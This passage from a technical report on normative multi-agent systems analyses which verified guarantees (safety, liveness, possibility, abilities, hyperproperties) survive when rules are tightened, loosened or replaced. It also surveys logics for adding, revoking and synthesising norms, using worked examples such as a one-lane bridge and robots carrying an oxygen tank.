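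With an explicit model and given rule sets, the checker evaluates the formula from the innermost subformulas outward. For each quantifier, it removes the transitions that the named rule set forbids and runs the usual CTL search on the rest. This takes polynomial time, so checking a formula that compares old and new rules takes little more time than checking each rule set separately. The problem is P-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time. If a symbolic program describes the system, the problem is PSPACE-complete, because a short program can generate exponentially many states.

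In the right-hand column, the formula names rule sets without specifying their rules, and the task is to determine whether some choice of forbidden transitions makes it true. This is synthesis, the automatic search for rules that achieve a goal. For the bridge, we could look for a rule set n that satisfies "O_n always not (onA and onB)" together with "O_n always P_n eventually onA" and the same for B. The base rule is a solution. Without the last two conditions, a rule that bars A from the bridge altogether would also be a solution.

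The method for given rules can easily test a proposed solution for an explicit model, so the problem is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can verify in polynomial time. Finding a solution is harder. Each of the 9 bridge states has two outgoing transitions, and a reasonable system may forbid either one or neither, which gives 3^9 = 19,683 candidates. A formula that names two unknown rule sets has about 387 million candidate pairs. Nobody knows a method that avoids exponential growth in every case, and NP-completeness suggests that none exists. Shoham and Tennenholtz had already shown in 1995 that synthesizing social laws is NP-complete, as Huang, Ruan and colleagues note in *Normative Multiagent Systems*.

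The problem is EXPTIME-hard when the program is symbolic and the rules are unknown. This means it is at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time, so it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. The result is only a lower bound, so the problem may be harder still.

### No memory, no ranking and no sanctions

A static normative system forbids the same transitions each time a state recurs. Huang and colleagues show that such systems cannot achieve some goals. In their example, a producer can fill one order per round, and two consumers keep ordering the same good. The goal is that every order always has a chance of being filled and is eventually filled on all paths. When both orders are open, a static system can either forbid serving one of the consumers or forbid nothing. A prohibition leaves that consumer with no chance, because it applies whenever both orders are open.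 Without a prohibition, the producer may serve the same consumer forever.

Their solution is a dynamic normative system, which has states of its own and so can give the consumers priority in turn or keep a queue of their orders. Applying it to a model produces pairs of a model state and a normative state, much as "first come, first served" on the bridge required splitting (w,w) in two. But the memory is now in the normative system, so the modeller does not have to foresee the need for it. Synthesis becomes harder, rising from NP-complete to EXPTIME-complete, and in the worst case the system needs exponentially many normative states.

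Norms in the symbolic language also have no order of priority. In the road example, the ambulance norm is supposed to override the others, so that a car may use the priority lane to let an ambulance through. But a command disabled by any norm stays disabled, so the lane norm stops the car from moving over even when an ambulance is behind it. The modeller has to write the exception into the lane norm's condition.

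Finally, a transition is either forbidden or not, so the logic cannot represent fines or treat one violation as worse than another. Huang and colleagues suggest assigning each action a cost instead of prohibiting it, but leave this to future work. Ågotnes and colleagues developed a separate logic of norm compliance for cases in which some agents break the rules, and Kaźmierczak, Pedersen and Ågotnes describe a model checker for a logic of this kind in *NORMC*.

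## Which guarantees survive when rules are tightened or loosened

Tightening the rules preserves safety. It also preserves liveness, provided that the new rules leave a legal step in every state and the original proof made no fairness assumption. The common rule of thumb that tightening can destroy liveness applies only when one of these conditions fails. Tightening most directly threatens possibility goals, which require that some desirable outcome can still happen.

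### Why liveness survives a smaller set of paths

If an amendment keeps all the old prohibitions and adds new ones, every infinite path that is legal under the new rules was already legal under the old ones, as in the monotonicity result. Any property that held on all the old legal paths therefore holds on all the new ones. This argument, path inclusion, covers liveness as well as safety.

In the bridge example, "some vehicle enters the bridge again and again" is a liveness property. It holds under the base rule because one vehicle moves at every step, so at least one of them repeats its cycle forever. It still holds if the authority adds "A gives way when both wait", and even if the authority bars A from the bridge, since B then keeps crossing.

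Ågotnes and colleagues describe four agents at a conference who take turns to claim or release one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Agent 1 needs the printer and a PC, Agent 2 the printer and a scanner, Agent 3 a scanner and a PC, and Agent 4 only a scanner. The rule is that an agent holding everything it needs must release it on its next turn. The goal is that each agent repeatedly holds everything it needs at once. If only Agents 1 and 2 comply, the other two can keep both scanners forever, so the goal fails. If Agent 3 complies as well, the goal holds. Agent 4's compliance would then only remove more possible paths, so it cannot break the goal.

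Path inclusion also applies when the rules are tightened during operation. Every step the vehicles take, before or after the change, is legal under the old rules, so the whole path has the property.

The result extends to nested formulas if all their path quantifiers are "on all paths". Grumberg and Long, in *Model Checking and Modular Verification* (1994), call the part of CTL containing these formulas ∀CTL. In ∀CTL, "not" may be applied only to basic statements such as "A is waiting", because negating "on all paths" would reintroduce "on some path". The response property "on all paths, always: if A is waiting, then on all paths, eventually A is on the bridge" belongs to ∀CTL, since "if A is waiting, then" can be written as "A is not waiting, or".

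The proof works from the inside of the formula outwards. The amendment doesn't change which basic statements are true in a state. For a formula that begins with "on all paths", suppose that the formulas inside it survive the amendment. Every path allowed by the new rules was also allowed by the old ones, and the inner formulas still hold at every state on it where they held before, so the whole formula survives too.

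### Dead ends

The argument depends on legal paths being infinite. The politeness rule, "do not enter while the other vehicle is waiting", breaks that assumption, because vehicles that obey it can get stuck after the sequence (a,a), (w,a), (w,w). Neither vehicle then enters the bridge again, although the base rule guaranteed that some vehicle would keep entering. Path inclusion doesn't apply, because the sequence that now ends there was only the beginning of a path under the base rule.

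Safety survives even in this case. Any collision would come at the end of a finite sequence of steps that were all legal under the old rules, and the old rules allowed no collisions.

A model checker that considers only infinite paths can give a misleading result here. The infinite legal paths are those that avoid (w,w). On them, a vehicle that waits while the other is away must enter at the next step, because the alternative leads to the dead end. "Whenever A waits, it eventually crosses" was false under the base rule without a fairness assumption, and it now comes out true. The change would look like an improvement to the designer, even though it can leave both vehicles stuck at (w,w).

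The politeness rule meets the weaker condition of Alechina and colleagues, that at least one run remains, because A can go round forever while B stays away. But the vehicles will stay on such a run only if B's driver foresees the dead end and keeps out of the queue, which neither rule requires. Reasonableness prevents such dead ends, including after a changeover, when the vehicles may be in a state they could never have reached under the new rules alone.

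The formula "on all paths, next false" is true exactly in the states from which no infinite path starts, so a checker can use it to find dead ends. The checker has to test each state that legal steps can reach individually. A test that starts with "on all paths, always" would miss the dead ends, because no infinite path passes through them.

### Fairness assumptions that change with the rules

If we add "B may never enter the bridge" to the base rule, the vehicles cannot collide, and no reachable state is a dead end because A can always move. But B can wait forever on the path that repeats (a,w), (w,w), (b,w).

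Before the amendment, "whenever B waits, it eventually crosses" was true under strong fairness. The looping path was already legal, but it was unfair because B could legally have entered in (a,w) and (w,w) and never did. After the amendment, B's entry is never legal. If strong fairness is defined over legal steps, it no longer requires B to enter, so the looping path counts as fair. The amendment therefore shrank the set of legal paths but added a path that violates the guarantee to the set of *fair* legal paths.

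The modeller can avoid this by defining fairness in terms of physically possible steps. The set of fair paths then stays the same whatever the rules are, so tightening the rules can only make some of those paths illegal, which preserves liveness. In this case, however, no fair path remains legal. If B ever starts waiting, it waits forever although it could physically enter at every moment, so the path is unfair. If B stays away forever, the path is also unfair, because B could have started waiting at every moment. Every claim about all fair legal paths is therefore vacuously true, including that B is certain to cross whenever it waits and that the vehicles are certain to collide at the next step.

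Earlier, every finite beginning of a path had a fair continuation, so a fairness assumption could not hide a collision. This no longer holds if the rules forbid a step that the fairness assumption requires. Grumberg and Long's logic quantifies only over fair paths, so the formula "on all paths, next false" holds exactly in those states from which no fair path starts. Checking it in the initial state (a,a) would expose the problem.

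Both definitions of fairness are acceptable, but the designer needs to know which one the tool uses, because the same amendment makes the response property fail under one and pass under the other. The checker reports that B starves if fairness is defined over legal steps, and that the model's assumptions about the drivers contradict the rules if it is defined over physical steps.

### Possibility goals

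The goal "On some path, eventually A is on the bridge" needs only one suitable path, but tightening may remove every such path, as the rule "A may never enter" does. A possibility goal is often quick to recheck if the designer has kept a path that proves it, such as (a,a), (w,a), (b,a) here. If the amendment forbids neither of this path's two steps and the new rules are reasonable, the vehicles can still take the path and continue from there, so the goal survives.

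The goal that B never loses its chance to cross combines both quantifiers. In normative temporal logic, with n1 as the old rule set, it reads "O_n1 always P_n1 eventually onB". Let n2 be stricter than n1. The monotonicity result of Ågotnes and colleagues lets the designer change the first name, which gives:

O_n2 always P_n1 eventually onB

The formula above means that vehicles following the new rules never reach a state from which the *old* rules would shut B out for good. The designer also wants them never to reach a state from which the new rules would do so, which requires n2 in both places. But permissions carry over only from a stricter rule set to a more liberal one, so the result does not justify the second change. Under the amendment "B may never enter", the formula above stays true but the one with n2 in both places is false, so no better result is possible.

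Loosening can break such a goal too. Suppose a collision blocks the bridge permanently, so the only step from (b,b) leads back to (b,b). Under the base rule, B can always leave the bridge. If the designer exempts A from the rule, A can drive into B, and then B can never leave. Each part of the nested formula is sure to survive only tightening or only loosening, so the designer has to check the formula again after any amendment.

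Grumberg and Long give "always still possible" as an example of a formula outside even ∀CTL*, the larger logic that adds universal quantifiers to all of LTL. In their experience, many formulas used in practice belong to ∀CTL and almost all to ∀CTL*. But they were writing about hardware such as a processor controller. Agents under a social law, unlike hardware, have goals that the rules should leave them free to pursue.

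The disagreement about liveness is partly about what the word means. Alechina and colleagues use it to mean that, after a normative update, desirable states "are still possible" with no sanctions or only an acceptable number. This report calls that a possibility property, and tightening can destroy it. But path inclusion protects liveness in Alpern and Schneider's sense.

### Loosening

Loosening adds legal paths, so it has the opposite effects. A path that proves a possibility goal remains legal, and loosening never creates a dead end. Ågotnes and colleagues state in one theorem that formulas using only "on all paths" remain true when transitions are removed, and formulas using only "on some path" remain true when transitions are added.

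Any guarantee about all paths needs to be checked again after a rule is loosened. For example, exempting A from the base rule makes collisions possible. If the authority drops "first come, first served", a waiting vehicle is no longer guaranteed to cross eventually, because B can now overtake A every time.

The conference example also has an odd possibility goal, which is that Agent 2 might never have everything it needs at once. If only Agent 2 complies with the release rule, the goal is true, because Agent 1 can keep the printer forever. If Agents 1, 2 and 3 all comply, it is false. Ågotnes and colleagues use this to show that it can be enough for a goal that some group complies, but not enough that a larger group does.

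### Abilities depend on whom the new rule binds

For ability goals, the designer also needs to know whose actions an amendment restricts. In the version of the bridge where a scheduler gives out turns and a vehicle may also stay put, suppose the designer adds two rules for B to the base rule: B must leave the bridge on its next turn, and B may not enter while A is waiting. In (w,b), A can now get onto the bridge whatever B does, by staying put until B has left and then entering on A's next turn, so ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F onA is true there.

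Suppose the authority adds a third rule for B, "do not join the queue while A is waiting". A's strategy still works, because it already worked against everything B was allowed to do, and B now has fewer options. If the new rule is instead "A may not enter while B is waiting", B can leave the bridge, rejoin the queue and stay there. Neither vehicle may then enter, so A loses its ability to cross.

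In general, restricting only the other players cannot take an ability away from a group, as long as those players keep at least one legal move in every state. Restricting the group itself can, because its winning strategy may use a move that is now forbidden. When rules are loosened, the group keeps its abilities if only it gains new moves, but new moves for the other players may defeat its strategy.

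The results for "on all paths" and "on some path" are the two extreme cases, where the group is empty and where it contains all the players, respectively. Tightening preserves the guarantee in the first case, because every restriction falls on players outside the group, but can remove it in the second, where every restriction falls on members.

These results affect how a designer should write a goal about access. If the formula requires only that some path leads A to the bridge, then "A can always still reach the bridge" is true under the base rule alone, because B might leave. A new rule that B may not leave while A is waiting makes it false. But if the designer has proved that A can always reach the bridge on its own, no reasonable new rule for B can break that guarantee.

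Some goals say that a group should *lack* an ability, and for these the effects of tightening and loosening are reversed. One safety property that Alechina and colleagues describe for multi-agent systems is that a group cannot force an undesirable outcome while incurring few sanctions. An example without sanctions is the goal that B cannot keep a waiting A off the bridge forever. This goal held under the first two rules for B, but once A may not enter while B is waiting, B can block A just by staying in the queue. So tightening can break even a goal classed as a safety property if the new rule binds the people the goal was meant to protect.

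### Amendments that change the states

The amendments so far only removed or restored transitions among the same states. "First come, first served" splits the state (w,w), so the new model has 10 states instead of 9, and its transitions are not a subset of the old ones. Simulation makes it possible to compare such models.

A simulation pairs states of the new model with states of the old one. In the definition by Grumberg and Long, it has to meet these conditions:

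- each initial state of the new model has a partner among the initial states of the old one;
- partners agree on every basic statement that the old model uses;
- for every fair path from a state in the new model, there is a fair path from its partner in the old model, and the two paths visit partners at every step.

They prove that every ∀CTL* formula true in the old model is then true in the new one. This is path inclusion again, but with matching paths instead of identical ones. For "first come, first served", both versions of (w,w) are paired with the old (w,w), and every other state is paired with itself. If we ignore the order of arrival, each path of the new model becomes a path that the base rule allows, so the absence of collisions carries over without a new check.

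Simulation also covers rules with memory, such as dynamic normative systems. Grumberg and Long prove that combining any model with a second component gives a model that the original simulates. Adding such a rule therefore preserves every ∀CTL* guarantee, however complicated the rule's memory is. If one such rule simulates another, it still does after each is combined with the traffic model, so the designer can compare the two rules instead of the two large systems. The designer still has to check separately for dead ends and missing fair paths.

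Whole paths are hard to match step by step, because whether a path is fair depends on all of it. *Fair simulation* turns the comparison into a game. One player moves through the new system and the other answers in the old one, and the answering player needs a strategy that matches every fair path with a fair path. Such a strategy exists exactly when every formula of a certain universal logic, read over fair paths, that holds in the old system also holds in the new one. If no such strategy exists, at least one formula of that logic is true of the old system and false of the new one, although it may not be a guarantee anyone wanted.

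### Goals that compare runs

Path inclusion does not preserve every hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. It satisfies the policy that the possible outputs do not depend on the secret, since both 0 and 1 are always possible. Removing every run except those that output the secret bit leaves a program that does nothing the original could not do, yet reveals the secret every time.

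The hyperproperties that survive tightening are the subset-closed ones, meaning those that hold for every part of a system if they hold for the whole. Clarkson and Schneider prove that all safety hyperproperties are subset-closed. If a smaller system violates a safety hyperproperty, some finite set of partial runs shows the violation. Those partial runs also occur in the larger system, so it already violated the hyperproperty. The requirement that two applicants who differ only in a protected trait get the same decision therefore survives tightening.

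Tightening the rules can break generalized noninterference, a policy against leaking secrets. The policy requires that for any two runs there is a third with the secret inputs of the first and the publicly visible events of the second. An amendment that removes the only such third run and leaves the other two breaks the policy. An equal-treatment goal can have the same form, for example "for every successful application from one district, there is a successful one from the other". Closing one kind of application may remove the only match for a successful application from the other district.

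In HyperLTL, the quantifiers at the front of a formula often determine whether a guarantee survives a rule change. *Model Checking Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2021) defines "for all runs" as requiring the rest of the formula to hold for every run in the system's set, and "for some run" as requiring it to hold for at least one. A formula with only "for all" quantifiers survives the removal of runs, one with only "for some" quantifiers survives the addition of runs, and one with both must be checked again after either change.

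A guarantee about an average can fail when an amendment removes runs. Suppose a service has three runs with response times of 0.3, 0.4 and 1.8 seconds. The mean is about 0.83 seconds, below a limit of one second. If an amendment removes the fastest run, the mean rises to 1.1 seconds and breaks the limit, although no run takes longer than before.

Tightening can also change probabilities. In the random version of the bridge, the chance that A is still waiting nine steps after (w,w) was 1/64. If the rule "A gives way when both wait" is added, A can enter only while B is away. The chance of another round of waiting then rises from 1/4 to 1/2, and the chance that A is still waiting after nine steps rises to 1/8. The target that at least 98% of waits end within nine steps held from (w,w) before the amendment but fails after it.

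### Replacement

When a replacement drops some prohibitions and adds others, the general results for tightening and loosening don't apply. But if a guarantee about all paths follows from the shared prohibitions alone, it holds under both the old and new rules, and the designer doesn't have to prove it again. For example, replacing "A gives way when both wait" with "B gives way when both wait" cannot cause a collision as long as the base rule stays. The guarantee that some vehicle keeps entering the bridge needs no prohibition at all, so every reasonable replacement keeps it. However, the base rule and "do not start waiting unless the other vehicle is away" share no forbidden transition, so a designer who replaces one with the other has to prove again that the vehicles cannot collide.

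The table assumes that the amended rules are reasonable, except in the first row, which addresses whether they are. If fairness concerns physical steps, the designer also has to confirm that a fair legal path remains, since otherwise a guarantee may hold only vacuously.

| Property class | Tightening | Loosening | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonableness | Check again | Kept | Check again |
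| Safety | Kept | Check again | Check again |
| Liveness and response, no fairness assumption | Kept | Check again | Check again |
| Liveness and response, fairness about legal steps | Check again | Check again | Check again |
| Liveness and response, fairness about physical steps | Kept | Check again | Check again |
| Possibility | Check again | Kept | Check again |
| Always still possible | Check again | Check again | Check again |
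| Ability of a group, if the amendment affects only others' actions | Kept | Check again | Check again |
| Ability of a group, if the amendment affects only its own actions | Check again | Kept | Check again |
| Hyperproperties with only "for all runs" | Kept | Check again | Check again |
| Hyperproperties that mix "for all" and "for some" | Check again | Check again | Check again |
| Averages over all runs and probability targets | Check again | Check again | Check again |

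## Logics with operators for adding and removing rules

Normative temporal logic compares rule sets already written out in full. Other logics include the amendment in the formula, so that [n]φ means that φ holds after the designer adds the norm n. A single formula can then describe several amendments in a row and what the agents do between them.

### Adding a norm to a running system

Knobbout, Dastani and Meyer, in *A Dynamic Logic of Norm Change* (2016), keep all transitions and mark forbidden states with a label v, for "violation". A norm consists of a condition, a label and a set of repair actions. It adds the label to every state that meets the condition until someone takes a repair action, which switches the norm off permanently.

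In one example, a traveller can enter and leave a train station. The station adds a norm that makes being inside a violation until the traveller buys a subscription. The update makes two copies of each state, one with the norm active and one with it off, and the traveller starts in an active copy. Entering now leads to a violation, but buying a subscription moves the traveller to the copies where the norm is off and entering is allowed.

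The result depends on when the station adds the norm. A traveller who is already inside at that moment is in violation at once. A traveller who bought a subscription the day before and enters afterwards is also in violation, because the norm always starts out active and the model doesn't record earlier purchases. Knobbout and colleagues prove that swapping the order of an update and an action doesn't change the outcome, provided the action is not a repair action. The modeller can protect earlier buyers by recording subscriptions in the state and limiting the condition to travellers without one. The logic also has norms that stay inactive until a trigger action, such as passing the gate without checking in. Adding one of these never puts anyone in violation at that moment.

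The order of amendments matters too. Suppose the station adds "being inside is violation v" and then "anyone in violation v owes a fine", where a second label marks the fine. A traveller inside gets both labels. In the reverse order, no state carries v yet when the station adds the fine norm, so the traveller gets only v. A legislator probably means such a fine to cover violations that later rules create, so the modeller would have to add the fine norm again after each amendment.

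Every formula with an update is equivalent to one without updates. For the subscription norm n, "[n] entering leads to v" first becomes "entering leads to a state where [n]v holds", since entering is not a repair action. This then becomes "entering leads to a state where the traveller is inside or v already holds", which a checker can test in the original two-state model. Applying the updates to the model instead would double the number of states each time, so ten updates would multiply it by 1,024. The rewriting also gives Knobbout and colleagues a complete set of axioms and a procedure that decides whether a formula is valid. But their formulas describe only specific finite sequences of actions and have no "always" or "eventually", so they cannot express that vehicles never collide.

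### Why repeal is not just another addition

Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018) observe in *Reasoning about Norms Revision* that Knobbout's work and that of Alechina, Dastani and Logan treat norm change as the addition of norms. Some of the norms in the work of Knobbout and colleagues remove the label v and work like permissions, but adding a permission can have a different effect from repealing a prohibition.

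Suppose that being in the station at night is already labelled as violation v. The authority adds a norm that labels being inside at any time as v, then tries to undo this by adding another norm that removes v from every state in which the traveller is inside. This also allows being inside at night, although nobody meant to change the night rule. A repeal would have restored the earlier labels. The modeller can avoid this problem by giving each norm its own label.

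Dell'Anna and colleagues instead define a revision as replacing one set of norms with another, and classify it by whether more or fewer paths violate the new set. In one example, cars must not exceed 15 km/h on a 10 km road, but the designer also wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes on it. At 15 km/h the trip takes 40 minutes, so drivers who obey the norm stay too long. Raising the limit to 20 km/h lets drivers finish the trip in 30 minutes. Their analysis is preliminary and does not include a logic for proving such effects.

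### Granting and revoking actions

Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann (2026), in *I Would If I Could*, cover both directions. Their logic, ATL with Dynamic Actions (ATL-D), extends alternating-time temporal logic with two operators:

- [φ : α → G]⁺ ψ is true if ψ holds after the agents in group G receive action α in every state where φ holds;
- [φ : α → G]⁻ ψ is true if ψ holds after the agents in G lose α in every state where φ holds.

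One operator can contain several lines of the form φ : α → G, which take effect simultaneously. The formula has(a, α) is true in a state if agent a has action α there.

In each round, every agent chooses one of its available actions, and the combination determines the next state. The modeller must specify the outcome of every combination, including those with actions that some agents lack. Those transitions stay disabled until the agents are granted the missing actions. An amendment can therefore only grant actions that the modeller has already described.

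In the main example, two robots carry an oxygen tank to Bob, who has a respiratory disorder. The salon, the balcony and Bob's room form a circle, in that order when moving left and in reverse when moving right. The tank moves only if both robots go in the same direction. Robot 1 can go left or right, but Robot 2 can only go left. The balcony is warm, and the tank should not get warm before it reaches Bob. The table shows five versions of the system, all with the tank starting in the salon. Galimullin and colleagues work through the first three, and the other two follow from their definitions.

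| Amendment | Robot 1's actions in the salon | Robot 2's actions in the salon | Can the tank get warm before it reaches Bob? | Can the robots deliver it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | left, right | left | Yes | Yes, in two steps over the balcony |
| Grant "right" to Robot 2 everywhere | left, right | left, right | Yes | Yes, in one step |
| The same grant, then revoke "left" from Robot 1 outside Bob's room | right | left, right | No | Yes, in one step |
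| Only revoke "left" from Robot 1 outside Bob's room | right | left | No | No |
| Only revoke "left" from Robot 2 outside Bob's room | left, right | left | Yes | Yes, in two steps over the balcony |

The formula for the third version is:

[true : right → {Robot 2}]⁺ [not atBob : left → {Robot 1}]⁻ ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ (atBob *releases* not warm)

Here "p *releases* q" means that q holds up to and including the first moment when p holds, or forever if p never does. Because the group is empty, the formula covers all paths. It is true, but it does not guarantee delivery, because Robot 2 can keep choosing "left" and leave the tank in the salon forever. In the fourth version, the tank stays cool only because it can never move. A designer who checks only the temperature goal would accept both versions.

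To evaluate a formula that begins with an update, the model checker goes through these steps:

1. For each line of the update, find the states where its condition holds.
2. For each agent and each state, collect the actions from the lines that name the agent and whose condition holds there.
3. For a grant, add these actions to those the agent already has. For a revocation, remove them, unless this would leave the agent with no action in that state. In that case, leave all its actions as they are.
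4. Evaluate the rest of the formula in the resulting model.

For the tank, the grant has the condition "true", so Robot 2 receives "right" in all three areas. The checker then evaluates "not atBob" in the updated model, finds that it holds in the salon and on the balcony, and removes "left" from Robot 1 in both. The remaining formula is ordinary ATL, and it is true because the tank can now only stay in the salon or go from there to Bob's room.

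The number of updated models is at most the length of the formula, and the checker can build and search each one in polynomial time. Model checking is therefore P-complete, as it is for ATL alone, even with amendments written into the formula.

ATL-D's updates cannot in general be rewritten as formulas without updates, unlike those of Knobbout and colleagues. For example, one model has a single state, where p is true and actions α and β both lead back to it. In a second model, the agent has only α, which leads back to the starting state, where p is also true, but β would lead to a state where p is false. No ATL formula distinguishes the two starting states, because ATL depends only on the actions agents have now. The ATL-D statement "after receiving β, the agent can make p false" is true only in the second model. Galimullin and colleagues also prove that neither grants nor revocations can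 replace the other.

*Changing the Rules of the Game* (2025) studies other updates to models of this kind. According to Galimullin and colleagues, these updates are quite general, but they do not change which actions an agent has or cover agents with partial information.

### Finding a small amendment

A designer may know what an amendment should achieve but not which amendment would achieve it. The bounded update existence problem is to decide whether some sequence of grants and revocations, of total size at most n, makes a given formula true in a given state. Galimullin and colleagues include the bound because large changes to a system may be undesirable or too expensive.

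The problem is NP-complete. It is in NP because a computer can guess a sequence and check it in polynomial time with the steps above. To show that it is as hard as any problem in NP, Galimullin and colleagues encode 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of truth values satisfies a list of logical conditions. They build a model with one agent in which the update must set a truth value for each variable. The goal is reachable exactly if the conditions can all be satisfied. The result holds even if the designer may use only grants or only revocations.

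The bound limits the length of the amendment, but a short amendment can change a lot. For example, granting an action under the condition "true" affects every state, while a narrow exception needs a longer condition. A search for the shortest amendment may therefore favour broad ones. It may also find one that breaks an old goal, unless the designer includes the old goals in the formula.

### Prohibitions that do nothing

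The exception in step 3 can make a written prohibition ineffective. In the last row of the table, the designer revokes "left" from Robot 2 to keep the tank off the balcony. But "left" is Robot 2's only action, so the checker leaves it in place, and the robots can still carry the tank outside. The algorithm gives no warning because it returns only the states where the formula is true. Checking the temperature goal would expose the failure, but checking some other goal might not. Adding "not has(Robot 2, left)" after the revocation tests the prohibition directly. That condition is false in the salon, so the prohibition had no effect there.

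A longer list of prohibitions can forbid less than a shorter one. Revoking "left" from Robot 1 works because it still has "right". Revoking both in the same operator would leave it with no actions, so it keeps both. If the designer revokes "left" and then "right" with separate operators, Robot 1 loses only "left". The results on tightening still apply to the transitions that an update actually disables, but the designer cannot infer these from the number of prohibitions. Galimullin and colleagues considered removing only some of the actions in such cases, but this would require ranking each agent's actions, which they leave for future work.

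Normative temporal logic excludes unreasonable rule sets, whereas ATL-D accepts a revocation and suspends it wherever it would leave an agent with no move. Suppose that, on the bridge, the vehicle whose turn it is has to move. The politeness rule, "do not enter while the other vehicle is waiting", matters only in (w,w), where entering is the only move. If the rule were written as a revocation, ATL-D would suspend it there, so it would change nothing.

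Galimullin and Kuijer (2024), in *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions*, use a similar convention, under which a law does not apply to an agent in any state where it would forbid that agent every action. Their laws allow an action only in states where a chosen ATL formula holds. For example, a law could let A join the queue only if A can get across whatever B does. In ATL-D, such a law corresponds to revoking the action in all states where the condition is false.

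The convention has an odd effect when two laws conflict. Suppose a robot can go left, go right or stop, and one law allows only "left" while another allows only "right". Galimullin and Kuijer define a product of laws, which allows only the actions that both laws allow. No action meets that condition here, so the definition gives the robot back all its original actions, including "stop", which both laws forbid. They also define a composition, which applies the second law to the result of the first. After the first law, the robot can only go left. The second law would forbid that too, so it does not apply, and the first law prevails. Checking a formula with these laws is P-complete, and finding laws that achieve a goal is NP-complete.

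### Norms as finite-state machines

Revocations in ATL-D, like static normative systems, have no memory. *Automatic Synthesis of Dynamic Norms for Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2022) uses regimented norms and represents each one as a Mealy machine, a finite-state machine that produces an output at every step. The machine reads the state of the environment, outputs the actions that are currently illegal for each agent, and moves to its next internal state. A norm that forbids an action once some event has occurred twice needs three internal states, for zero, one and two occurrences.

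In a small example, Agent 2 can ask Agent 1 to work or can wait. If it asks, Agent 1 works in the next step, and otherwise it rests. Agent 1 should get two steps of rest after each step of work. A machine with two internal states can enforce this by forbidding Agent 2 to ask while Agent 1 is working and for one more step, then allowing it again. Without memory, the norm could not distinguish the first step of rest from the second. It would have to forbid asking whenever Agent 1 rests, so Agent 2 could ask at most once, at the start.

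Some goals in this framework concern what agents are able to do. A strategic permission requires that a group be able to bring something about. For example, an ambulance must be able to park in its own space. A strategic prohibition requires that a group be unable to bring something about. For example, juvenile delinquents must not be able to hold a road race. Banning everyone from driving fast would stop the race but also slow the ambulances. Banning only the delinquents from driving fast stops the race without affecting the ambulances' permission. Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues suggest protecting old objectives by adding them to the new one before searching for a norm.

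They turn the search for a norm into a search for a strategy by adding a player to the game whose only moves are to declare actions illegal for the others in the next step. A suitable norm exists if and only if this player has a strategy that makes the objective true. A program can translate that strategy back into a machine.

The objectives can be any formula of ATL*, which extends ATL as CTL* extends CTL. The running time depends on the number k of alternations between "there is a strategy" and "for all strategies" in the formula. Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues summarise the result as (k+1)-EXPTIME, where the number in front is the height of a tower of exponentials. In 2-EXPTIME, for example, the running time can grow like 2 to the power of 2 to the power of a polynomial. Their theorem is more precise, giving k+1 for formulas that begin with "there is a strategy" and k+2 for those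 that begin with "for all strategies". A strategic permission therefore takes at most doubly exponential time and a strategic prohibition in general at most triply exponential time. These are upper bounds, so faster methods may exist.

### Removing norms to meet a new objective

The norm removal problem is to determine whether dropping some of a system's existing norms would make a new objective true. The method of Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues tests every possible selection of norms, and m norms have 2^m selections. Ten norms give 1,024 selections, and thirty give more than a billion.

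The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete in the size of the formula and takes exponential time in the number of norms. Checking an ATL* formula under a single fixed rule set is already 2EXPTIME-complete, so the double exponential does not show that repeal itself is that hard.

The results on loosening can sometimes make the search unnecessary. If the objective uses only "on all paths" and fails under the current, reasonable rules, it also fails after any removal. If it uses only "on some path" and removing some of the norms achieves it, then removing all of them does too. A designer has to search among the selections when the objective mixes the two, for example when a new possibility goal must hold together with the old safety goals.

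### Whether agents can tell that the rules have changed

Agents may also learn something about their surroundings from an amendment. Galimullin and colleagues extend ATL-D to agents with partial information. In this version of the tank example, Robot 1 recognises only Bob's room, by its strong Wi-Fi signal, and Robot 2 recognises only the balcony, by its temperature. Granting "right" to Robot 2 everywhere no longer ensures delivery in one step, because Robot 1 cannot tell the salon from the balcony and so does not know which way to go when it is in the salon.

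The designer can instead grant "right" only where the tank is neither in Bob's room nor in a warm place, and inform both robots of this condition. Both can then work out whether they are in the salon, and they can deliver the tank in one step. Checking formulas of the logic is Δ₂ᵖ-complete with or without updates, meaning that it takes polynomial time if the computer can get instant answers to NP problems.

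Huang and colleagues ask whether a newcomer can find out which rules are in force by taking part. The newcomer knows a list of possible normative systems, one of which applies, but sees only part of each state. The stronger requirement is that it will recognise the right system after some number of steps, whatever it does. Checking this takes polynomial time. The algorithm pairs runs under the actual rules with runs under other rules that look the same to the newcomer, and the requirement fails if some pair can continue forever. The weaker requirement is that the newcomer has some way to find out. Checking this is PSPACE-complete, because the checker has to keep track of every state that fits the observations so far.

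In Huang and colleagues' producer example, now with many consumers, the system is either a fixed rotation or a queue. If every consumer orders at the start and again after being served, both systems produce the same sequence, and the newcomer can never tell which one it is in. If the newcomer may cancel and repeat its request, it can find out, because doing so changes its place in the queue but not in the rotation. A newcomer that never tries this may not find out. When they replace the rotation with one that skips every other consumer, the newcomer recognises the system whatever it does.

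The same definitions apply to an agent that missed the announcement of an amendment and considers both the old and the new rules possible. If the amendment only tightened the rules, every path that is legal now was also legal before, so the agent can never become certain that the new rules are in force by watching others comply. On the bridge, if B enters first every time both vehicles wait, the agent can't tell whether A must give way or just happens to be slow. If the amendment loosened the rules, an agent that knows everyone complies can be certain that the new rules are in force once it sees a single step that the old rules forbade.

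## Rules that agents can break

Agents can break a rule that is enforced only by a fine, so a proof about legal paths doesn't cover what happens after a violation. A designer who amends such a rule also has to check what a violation costs, whose compliance a guarantee depends on, and whether agents have a reason to comply.

### Norms with a trigger, a deadline and a fine

Alechina and colleagues build a conditional norm from four parts: a condition, an obligation or prohibition, a deadline and a sanction. The norm comes into force in a state that meets the condition and stays in force even if the condition later stops holding. An agent obeys an obligation by reaching the required state before the deadline, and violates it if the deadline comes first. A prohibition ends at its deadline, and an agent violates it by reaching the forbidden state before then. Once agents have obeyed or violated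 the norm, it lapses until a state meets the condition again.

On the bridge, one half of "first come, first served" looks like this:

- Condition: A is waiting and B is away.
- Prohibition: B is on the bridge.
- Deadline: A is on the bridge.
- Sanction: a queue-jumping fine, q.

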